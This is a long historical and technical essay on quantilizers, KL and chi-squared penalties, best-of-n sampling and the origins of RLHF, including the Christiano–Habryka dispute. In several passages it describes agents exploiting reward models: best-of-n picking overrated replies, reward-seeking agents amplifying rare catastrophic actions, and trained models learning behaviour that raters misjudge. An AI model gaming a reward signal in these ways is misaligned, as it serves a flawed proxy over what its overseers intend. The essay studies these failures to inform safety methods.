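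Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and replace it. Their alternative uses the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio itself instead of the average of its logarithm:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

KL is so lenient because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. In the disaster example, the ratio is 100,000. A tenth of that is 10,000, but a tenth of its logarithm is about 1.2. Limiting C gives a weaker version of Taylor's guarantee. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's expected cost is at most the square root of the product of C and the reference policy's average squared cost.

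The three measures can be compared by setting each limit so that it just admits a 0.01-quantilizer, then asking how likely the one-in-a-million disaster could become:

| Limit on the policy | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No ratio above 100 | 0.01% |
| Average ratio of at most 100 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most ln 100 (4.6 nats) | 38% |

Huang and colleagues change one line of code in direct preference optimization. They justify the change by "pessimism", the principle of assuming the worst where data are thin, which comes from offline reinforcement learning, where training uses a fixed dataset. They prove that their method competes with the best policy the data cover well, and that it never does much worse than the reference policy. In effect, machine learning theorists independently found the penalty's weakness and moved partway toward Taylor's limit.

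### When the reference policy is itself a copy

Both methods depend on the reference policy being safe. Taylor suggested a distribution based on what a person would do, but in practice developers have a model trained to predict what people would do. Cohen and colleagues showed that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can then amplify those actions.

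Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the predictor is only about the number of bits needed to describe the event and the goal, plus some overhead. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning. Its behavior fit most of the argument, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

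Cohen and colleagues direct this argument at KL constraints, but it also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. Taylor's inequality still holds, but it now bounds the quantilizer's expected cost by a multiple of the predictor's expected cost instead of the person's. If the predictor assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a catastrophic action in some new situation, a 0.01-quantilizer can take that action 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which in theory would protect both methods. The version they analyze requires too much computation to run.

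### Best-of-n sampling

A different technique, best-of-n sampling, is much closer to Taylor's. A language model writes n replies to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues call the method simple and popular. They cite its use in summarization work by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and in WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, in 2021. Meta later trained Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, much as Carey had trained on the best demonstrations.

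Best-of-n can return a reply only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the original model. Best-of-100 therefore returns the one-in-a-million disaster with probability at most 1 in 10,000. For any non-negative measure of harm, the expected harm is also at most n times the original model's. This is Taylor's guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

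Best-of-n also stays close to the base model in KL divergence. Many papers had reported the divergence as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats. If the model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

The two methods still weight replies differently. If replies are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a quantilizer gives equal weight to everything above 1 − q and none to the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the best-of-n weight for rank u as nu^(n−1), so a poor reply can still be chosen if all the others are worse. Best-of-10 returns a reply from the top tenth only 65% of the time.

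Whether a quantilizer or best-of-n is better depends on whether the ratio limit or the KL divergence is held fixed. With a ratio limit of 10, a quantilizer's reply outscores a random reply from the original model 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. If the KL divergence is instead fixed at best-of-10's 1.4 nats, the quantilizer's rate drops to 88%. Taylor's optimality theorem explains the first result. The second is an example of a general advantage that Beirami and colleagues found for best-of-n over a method they call rewind-and-repeat.

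Rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing replies until one scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues derive the resulting distribution, in which a reply that passes has its original probability divided by the chance of passing, and a reply that fails has probability zero. Apart from ties, this is a quantilizer with q equal to the chance of passing. These specialists at Google worked out its KL divergence and win rate under a different name, eight years after Taylor's quantilizer paper. Their reference list includes the papers by Stiennon and others that made best-of-n standard, but not Taylor's.

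A missing citation in a 2024 theory paper is weak evidence about what Stiennon's team knew in 2020. Christiano was on that team and may well have known of quantilizers. But almost anyone with a scoring function would try drawing several samples and keeping the best, so the team would hardly have needed quantilizers to think of it.

The ratio bound doesn't make best-of-n safe from a bad reward model, because the bound loosens as n grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose with n and then fell, as the method increasingly picked replies that the reward model overrated. They proved that a well-chosen n gives the best achievable result only under the strict condition that the desired replies are not too many times likelier under the target policy than under the original model. This condition is a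 bound on Taylor's maximum ratio, used here as an assumption about the problem. Their own method applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers, without retraining it, and provably doesn't get worse as n grows.

Two papers from 2026 study other fixes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical replies, on which the reward model is least reliable, without changing the sampling. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a noisy variant of best-of-n. Under its assumptions, exploitation of reward errors grows without bound as n rises in plain best-of-n but levels off in the noisy variant.

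### The theorem and the advice

Taylor's lasting original contribution is arguably the theorem, not the advice to stay near a safe policy. That advice was not new. KL control was eight years old in 2015, and MIRI itself presented quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, the old idea of settling for a good enough option. Even sampling from the top fraction had a precedent. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, a 2013 conference paper, describes an established search method that samples solutions, keeps a top percentage, refocuses the sampling on those and repeats. Repetition removes any fixed ratio bound, but a single round is close to quantilization.

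The theorem adds a reason to limit the largest ratio rather than some other measure of closeness. If all we know about the hidden costs is that they are never negative, no weaker limit is enough. The disaster example shows that this difference matters.

The mathematical guarantee is only one line long, though, and neighboring fields had similar tools. The average ratio C is a standard quantity in offline reinforcement learning, where it measures how well a dataset covers a policy, and Huang and colleagues cite work on such coefficients from as early as 2010. Taylor's more distinctive steps were to treat the cost as unknown and possibly adversarial, and to show which agent is then optimal. Carey extended the theorems, and Tom Everitt and colleagues analyzed quantilization in multi-step problems in 2017, but Taylor's ideas have had little visible effect on how anyone trains a language model.

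The reason may be that the theorem's limit on how much more likely an action can become holds back good actions as much as bad ones. If the original model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000. Reinforcement learning is useful largely because it makes rare successes common, and the developers who have dropped the KL penalty from their reasoning models evidently want to move further from the original model. The defense of Taylor is right about where the originality lies, but the result is lasting only in the sense that it is still true and still useful for thinking about the problem.

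Calling the KL penalty an accidental quantilizer therefore relabels it in retrospect, and the label fits badly. It is accurate only for the exact optimum with a bounded reward and a fixed β, and even then the cap is usually very large. The sampling procedure can fairly be described as independently rediscovered. Carey says that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues "independently rediscovered" quantilization in 2017 as a way of planning with a learned model of the world, and rewind-and-repeat looks like another instance. Taylor wasn't the first to sample from a top fraction either, since the cross-entropy method already did so.

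Nobody seems to have adopted the use Taylor had in mind, which is to choose the strength of optimization from an estimate of the harm the reference policy already does. The calculation is easy for best-of-n. If one reply in a million from the original model does serious harm, and a developer can accept one in 50,000, then n can be at most 20. Papers on best-of-n usually judge n by win rate, KL divergence or regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward).

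## Learning rewards from human comparisons, up to 2017

Quantilizers and KL penalties both require a score from another source, which in RLHF is a reward model. Researchers in robotics and machine learning worked out most of the technique of reward modeling between 2008 and 2012, in small simulations. In 2017 a team that included Paul Christiano made it work with deep neural networks, motivated largely by AI safety.

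### Turning choices into a reward

A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The reward model gives a reward to each moment of each clip, and adding these up produces the totals R_A and R_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, then predicts the person's choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

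Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 points.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. It staggers forward in clip A and falls over in clip B. The reward model currently gives A a total of 1.5 and B a total of 0.5, so it predicts that the person will choose A with probability 73.1%. Training reduces the model's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.313 if the person chooses A and 1.313 if the person chooses B. A surprising choice also changes the model more. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals has size 0.269 if the person chooses A, and 0.731 with the opposite sign if the person chooses B.

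Many such answers can be used to place the options on a single scale. If people choose A over B three times in four, the best fit puts A's score above B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If they also choose B over C three times in four, A's score is 2.20 above C's, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two.

Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the predicted reward. The reward model can score millions of moments that no person sees, so people need to judge only a small sample. As the agent's behavior changes, people compare new clips, and the developers refit the reward model.

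### Tetris, swarm robots and chemotherapy

The TAMER system learned from approval instead of comparisons. A person watched the agent and pressed one key to approve of what it had just done and another to disapprove. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trained a model to predict how much the trainer would approve of each action in each situation, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds up future rewards, but Knox and Stone saw no need for this because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads.

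Nine people trained Tetris-playing agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automated method eventually reached more than 586,000 lines, but it learned nothing in its first 500 games. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the system spread the feedback from each key press over what the car had done 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and so give the same play less approval later. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, since people only have to judge which behavior is better.

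Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag turned to comparisons because of swarm robots, which are large groups of small and possibly unreliable machines. People may know what they want the swarm to achieve, but not what reward to give each robot for its part. An expert can hardly demonstrate the right behavior either, because a person can't stand in for one robot in a swarm. Simulators don't solve the problem, since they need a lot of computation for large swarms and are inaccurate when the robots differ slightly from one another. But an expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

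Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), built a training loop that uses such judgments. The robot shows a behavior, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a learning algorithm fits a score to the rankings. The robot then searches for a new behavior that scores well and differs from those it has already shown. The system clusters sensor and motor readings into states and describes each behavior by the share of time the robot spent in each state. The score is a weighted sum of those shares.

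In a maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 behaviors on average, while a search that used the rankings directly needed 140. When two robots had to explore an area together, using the learned score made progress about ten times as fast. The robots were simulated, though, and the expert was a rule, such as preferring whichever attempt came closer to the goal.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose more carefully which attempt to show the expert. It considers many possible weightings that fit the rankings so far. Under each weighting, it scores a candidate attempt by the value of either that attempt or the current favorite, whichever is better. It then shows the candidate with the highest estimated average score. The rankings again came from a rule standing in for the expert. After about 15 of them, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement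 learning on both the car in the valley and a simulated cancer treatment, even though inverse reinforcement learning had the advantage of an expert's demonstration.

Their fitting method was not Bradley-Terry. It required the preferred attempt to lead by at least 1 and charged for any shortfall. If the preferred attempt leads by d, the two charges are

$$\text{Akrour: } \max(0,\,1-d) \qquad\qquad \text{Bradley-Terry: } \ln(1+e^{-d})$$

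When the preferred attempt scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is zero under Akrour's rule and 0.313 under Bradley-Terry. Both rules raise the preferred attempt's score relative to the other's, but only Bradley-Terry gives a probability for each answer.

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues objected to made-up rewards in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). Earlier work on simulated chemotherapy had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, a number they called arbitrary. They instead preferred one treatment to another if the patient survived only under the first, or if the patient survived under both and the first was no worse for either tumor size or toxicity. Some pairs of treatments could not be compared this way, which their method allowed. The method used 1,000 simulated patients to learn to rank the possible doses for each patient state. Unlike RLHF, it did not fit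 a reward to the preferences.

The short clips came from a group at Oregon State University. Akrour and colleagues had remarked in both of their papers that an expert may like or dislike only part of an attempt, but their expert judged whole attempts. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed pairs of clips that began in the same state and usually lasted 10 time steps. They assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind, prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do, and sometimes errs when the two clips are almost equally close. The probability of each answer followed the cumulative normal curve, which, once rescaled, never differs from the Bradley-Terry curve by more than about one percentage point.

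A program answered all the questions, and the choice of questions mattered a great deal in some tasks. On the car in the valley, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, while on a swinging robot 25 random questions were enough.

This line of work is now called preference-based reinforcement learning. By 2012, researchers had used learned scores, comparisons of short clips, methods for choosing questions, and a loop that alternated between asking questions and training. They had not applied these methods to large tasks, and of these four groups, only Knox and Stone had tested their system with people.

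### Value learning and approval

The alignment literature on learning human values was small. According to *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the main work on the topic within AI safety was a paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that does not know which utility function it should serve. The LessWrong reference page *Value learning* quotes the central definition, in which the agent holds a pool of utility functions and gives each a probability based on its history of actions and observations. If h is that history, the value the agent expects is

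$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

and it chooses its actions to make this as high as possible. Suppose it gives 80% to a utility function under which some plan is worth 10 and 20% to one under which the plan is worth −50. The expected value is 8 − 10 = −2, so the agent prefers doing nothing (worth 0) to a plan that people probably want.

This definition does not specify where the probabilities come from. An engineer would still have to decide what counts as evidence, how a person's values affect their answers, and how to compute the sum for a realistic pool of utility functions. Machine learning researchers were already working on part of this problem. In the same year, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gave a Bayesian method for deriving a probability distribution over an agent's preferences from observations of the agent.

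Christiano's posts of 2014 and 2015 came closer to a working system. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an agent that picks the action its operator would rate highest after careful thought. TAMER's rule is nearly the same, but the approval it predicts is a quick key press rather than a considered judgment.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a procedure. The system carries out 99% of its actions without review. For the other 1%, a second learner decides whether to challenge the action, and if it does, a person scores the action as good or bad, with help from other agents of the same kind. The first learner trains on those scores. The procedure uses no comparisons and no separate reward model. Christiano stressed that it was "code we could literally write today" and expected to work on building such systems next.

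The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million steps. Under this procedure, a person would have reviewed up to 500,000 of those steps, which could take more than 550 hours at four seconds each.

Christiano addressed the cost in *Efficient feedback*, the post closest to the later algorithm. It recommends comparisons over scores because people would have to keep adjusting their scores as the system improved, a problem Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. It also recommends asking about the most informative cases and using unlabeled data, and describes both as standard research problems in machine learning. Christiano's posts therefore contain much of the 2017 method, but those parts were already in the machine learning literature, and the posts report no experiments.

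### The experiments of 2017

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. Their system ran three processes at once: a neural network acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and a reward model learned from the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per answer.

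The team allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. If the model scores one clip 10 points higher than another and the person picks the lower-scoring one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, while the adjusted formula gives a loss just below 3, so one careless answer can't distort the model much.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward did slightly better than agents that received that reward directly. The team suspected this was because the learned reward gave more useful feedback partway through a task.

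Atari games were harder. The team blanked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Agents learned substantially in most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because random exploration rarely leads to passing other cars and people rewarded any progress toward doing so.

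The method needed little human attention. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 steps in total, or 0.55% of the 50 million training steps. Christiano and colleagues put the feedback at under 1% of the agent's interactions. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so further savings on labor would not have helped much.

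In less than an hour, members of the team used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious reward formula. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg and the car in the video game Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

The reward model worked only while the team kept collecting new comparisons. When the team collected them all at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The agents started from random networks, so there was no original policy worth preserving, and the team used no KL penalty. Instead, it relied on new comparisons to correct the reward model's errors.

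This system averaged the predictions of three reward models. The average resembles Dewey's sum over a pool of three equally probable utility functions, but only in retrospect. The team trained several models partly to find clips on which the models disagreed, and compared this approach to earlier work on robot learning. Dewey's agent would also value an action for what it might reveal about the right utility function, whereas the 2017 agent's objective includes no reward for such information.

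The system differs even more from approval-direction. In Christiano's formalism, the agent picks the action that the operator would rate highest. The 2017 agent maximizes predicted reward over time, so it may take an action that nobody would approve of if that action leads to high predicted reward later. On this point, TAMER, published years before the posts, is closer to Christiano's formalism than his own experiment is.

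### Whose idea it was

The match with preference-based reinforcement learning is much closer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They used the Bradley-Terry formula in place of Akrour's margin rule and Wilson's normal curve, but the loop is the same. The 2017 algorithm therefore can't plausibly be called an independent rediscovery.

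*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) claims scale as its main contribution. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom, while its tasks had dozens or used the raw pixels of a video game. Its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short. The paper unfairly attributes hand-coded features to Akrour's work, although *APRIL* (2012) builds its features automatically from the robot's own readings.

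*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) cites Bostrom, Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) on the danger that an AI system's objective will not match what people value. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. *Concrete Problems* sorts accident risks partly by whether they come from a wrong objective function. The 2017 paper also notes that its method can be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistance game.

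They cite neither Dewey nor Christiano's posts. We can infer almost nothing from the omission of the posts, since Christiano obviously knew his own work. The team could have learned of Dewey's idea from Bostrom's book, which discusses value learning, but no part of the algorithm seems to depend on that idea.

Researchers' vocabulary is weak evidence of their motives here. Akrour and colleagues called their learned score a "system of values" in 2011, and one of them later gave a talk titled *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, 2013). The title sounds like alignment research, but the talk was about how to train robots with limited resources.

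Someone else would probably have combined human feedback with deep learning soon if the 2017 team had not. In September 2017, three months after the team's paper appeared, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to tasks with high-dimensional inputs such as images, but it used real-time scores instead of comparisons. Researchers had also begun to scale up related methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. Without the 2017 team, the version based on comparisons might have taken another year or two, though this is only a guess.

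The best argument for crediting alignment ideas is that concern about misaligned objectives gave this team a reason to try the experiment. Christiano had announced a plan to build systems that learn from human approval, and he then helped build one that learns from human preferences. The posts were therefore probably among the causes of the experiment, through his involvement rather than through a citation. The experiment needed people who understood deep reinforcement learning and thought human judgment worth studying more than it needed money, since many robotics laboratories could have afforded $61 for a run.

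But a researcher with the same worry could have read Akrour and Wilson and built the same system without ever seeing V(a) or Dewey's sum. Alignment researchers deserve much of the credit for showing that reward learning works at scale, but little of that credit is for their formalisms, except as part of the thinking that led Christiano to the problem. The credit for the algorithm belongs mostly to the people who were trying to train robots.

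## Human feedback for language models: who else was doing it, and how much sooner it came

In the 2017 experiments, agents learned to play video games and control simulated robots. Human judgment had a more obvious use in text, since no program can reliably determine whether a summary is good. Between 2017 and 2019, while OpenAI was moving its method to language models, at least four other groups trained text systems on human judgments or prepared to do so.

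### Translation, summaries and chatbots

Translation researchers started first, in 2015, by studying how a system can learn when it produces one translation, receives a score for it and never sees the correct answer. They called this bandit learning, after the slot machine, where a gambler sees only the payout of the lever just pulled. This approach was attractive because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one, and Facebook was already asking users to give its translations one to five stars.

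Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". They wrote this in July 2017, a month after Christiano's team published its paper, which they don't mention. During training, a program, not people, scored each translation by BLEU, a measure of how closely its wording matches a reference translation, and then distorted the scores to imitate human raters. With undistorted scores, one pass through about 167,000 German sentences raised the system's average BLEU by 2.8 points. When the scores were as noisy as those of real raters, the gain fell by about 30%.

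Real ratings proved harder to use. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier, failed attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site had given to translated product titles. They blamed the failure on unreliable ratings, so they recruited university students who knew both German and English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

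The students agreed little in either task. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, but the team had no such correction for comparisons. The team then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgment and trained a translation system against it. The model based on ratings raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1, and the one based on comparisons raised it to 27.8. The team took its formula for comparisons from the 2017 paper, so that paper influenced the work, but the ratings model, which performed better, didn't need the formula.

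Kreutzer and colleagues also worried that their system would start producing translations for which the reward model was no longer valid. They sampled conservatively, so that the system mostly tried wordings to which it already assigned high probability. Ziegler's team later gave the same concern as one reason for its KL penalty.

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted to produce summaries suited to one reader and one topic. Their paper, *APRIL*, shares its name with Akrour's algorithm of 2012. It describes a system that fits a Bradley-Terry model to the reader's comparisons between pairs of draft summaries, then uses reinforcement learning to search for a summary that ranks highly. An older method from the translation researchers discarded each comparison after one training step and needed hundreds of thousands of them, even from a simulated user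 who never made mistakes. Learning a ranking lets the system keep using the information from each comparison.

*Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), an extended version of the 2018 paper, reports that ten comparisons were enough to beat both the older method and systems that used no feedback from the reader. The 2018 paper mentions Christiano's experiments in passing, and the 2019 paper discusses them at more length, partly to point out that his method still did badly on some robotics tasks after 5,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues name the older translation method, not Christiano's, as the closest to their own.

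Members of the same laboratory then did work very similar to OpenAI's. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to existing crowd-worker ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, then trained two summarizers against it with reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE, the usual measure of overlap with a reference summary. On 20 test articles, readers rated the system trained on the learned reward higher than the same system trained on ROUGE 75% of the time, and lower 15% of the time.

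Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper, although three of them, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, had discussed it in print three months earlier. A historian who had only the September reference list might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the Darmstadt group had reached reward learning without knowing of Christiano's work.

Amazon had the most human data. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) used more than 15,000 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was interesting. The team trained a model to predict these answers, then used its predictions to choose among 15 candidate replies and as an extra term in ordinary training. Doing both raised the average engagement rating from 1.80 to 2.31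 out of 5. The team used no reinforcement learning and didn't cite the 2017 paper. Their method of choosing among scored candidates is nearly best-of-n sampling, but they presented it as an extension of earlier work on reranking.

| Group | Task | Human judgments used in training | How the system learned | Cites the 2017 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Translation | None (simulated ratings) | Reinforcement learning on the scores | No |
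| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translation | Ratings of 800 translations, or comparisons of 400 pairs | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Summaries for one reader | About ten comparisons per topic | Learned ranking, then reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues | News summaries | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | No |
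| Yi and colleagues | Chatbot replies | Annotations of over 15,000 conversations | Learned score for choosing replies and as an extra loss | No |

The translation work clearly had its own origins, and the Amazon work probably did too. The Darmstadt group knew the 2017 paper but built on the method from the translation work and on older work in preference learning. So language researchers would have tried human feedback without OpenAI, as some already had.

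They had far less computing power, though. The first Darmstadt system ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Böhm's team built its reward model on Google's language model BERT but did not fine-tune BERT, because doing so on long articles took too many resources and the team had little data.

### OpenAI's 60,000 comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues cite all of these groups. They credit Böhm's team with the more detailed study of news summaries and describe their own interest as human feedback in general, at larger computational scale. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and built the reward model from the same network. Because their raters chose among four texts at a time, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula:

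$$P(\text{text } i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

If one text scores a point higher than three others with equal scores, the model predicts that raters will pick it 47.5% of the time, compared with 25% if all four scored the same.

For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. The team also trained a model using its existing Amazon review classifier to measure cheerfulness, instead of human choices. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

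Summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results are harder to interpret:

| The model with human feedback against | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 96% | 91% |
| A model with supervised training on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The reference summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The method beat human writers but lost to copying the first three sentences, so it had probably learned something other than good summarizing. The models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and copied sentences are usually true. When the team checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the model with human feedback was accurate in 26 from one and 29 from the other, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries by people.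 The team concluded that its raters were judging something different from the quality it had in mind.

Their raters were also about as inconsistent as Kreutzer's students. Team members agreed with one another on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%, so the last two figures come to about 0.17 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

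*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in this line of work. Ziegler's team published its agreement rates and discussed the problem openly, so the objection is unfair to them. But it is a reasonable complaint about the field, which had little idea how much noise a reward model could tolerate.

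### From summaries to ChatGPT

Christiano recounts the history of the project in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, the first idea was to use artificial feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei argued that real human feedback would be more convincing. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped build a prototype with an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then joined, started a larger team in 2018, and finished the first language project in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish it in the first half of 2018.

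Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In its next paper, by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, the team improved the summaries until the method seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe came to lead the work on products, which resulted in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the research team. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Christiano believes a team under John Schulman built it.

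Two other laboratories had trained chatbots with RLHF by then, but neither is evidence of independent discovery. Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote both the 2017 and 2019 papers, had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. DeepMind had been a partner in the 2017 experiments, and Irving co-wrote the paper announcing its RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. Google's LaMDA, from early 2022, is more informative because Google had a strong dialogue model and could easily have read OpenAI's papers, yet it trained LaMDA without RLHF.

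### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano published the post two months after ChatGPT came out, to defend the decision to work on RLHF. He argued, among other things, that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits, because imitating good examples works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

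They disagree first about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano says RLHF was certain to come eventually, and that OpenAI's researchers did it before it was commercially important. He thinks Schulman, who already specialized in reinforcement learning, would have built RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted RLHF, Christiano thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

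Habryka answers that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up an RLHF pipeline, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Habryka doesn't count Schulman as independent either, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercialization. Habryka asks for examples of RLHF teams that did not descend from Christiano's, and says that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else doing RLHF. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens the point.

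The academic groups partly answer Habryka's request. Böhm's team, which had no OpenAI staff, trained summarizers on a reward learned from human ratings in the same year as Ziegler's team did. But Habryka was asking about companies with large models and a reason to sell them, and the record before ChatGPT supports Habryka on that narrower question.

A critic of the post argued that if RLHF was inevitable, doing it early achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. If so, the same head start determines both the benefit and the harm. A defender of RLHF research can't claim two years of earlier safety work and only two weeks of earlier commercialization without explaining the difference. Christiano's explanation is that companies had little use for RLHF until their models improved, while safety researchers could learn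 from it straight away.

### What the estimates measure

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this was far too high until Habryka explained that it was a share of all spending on AI, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

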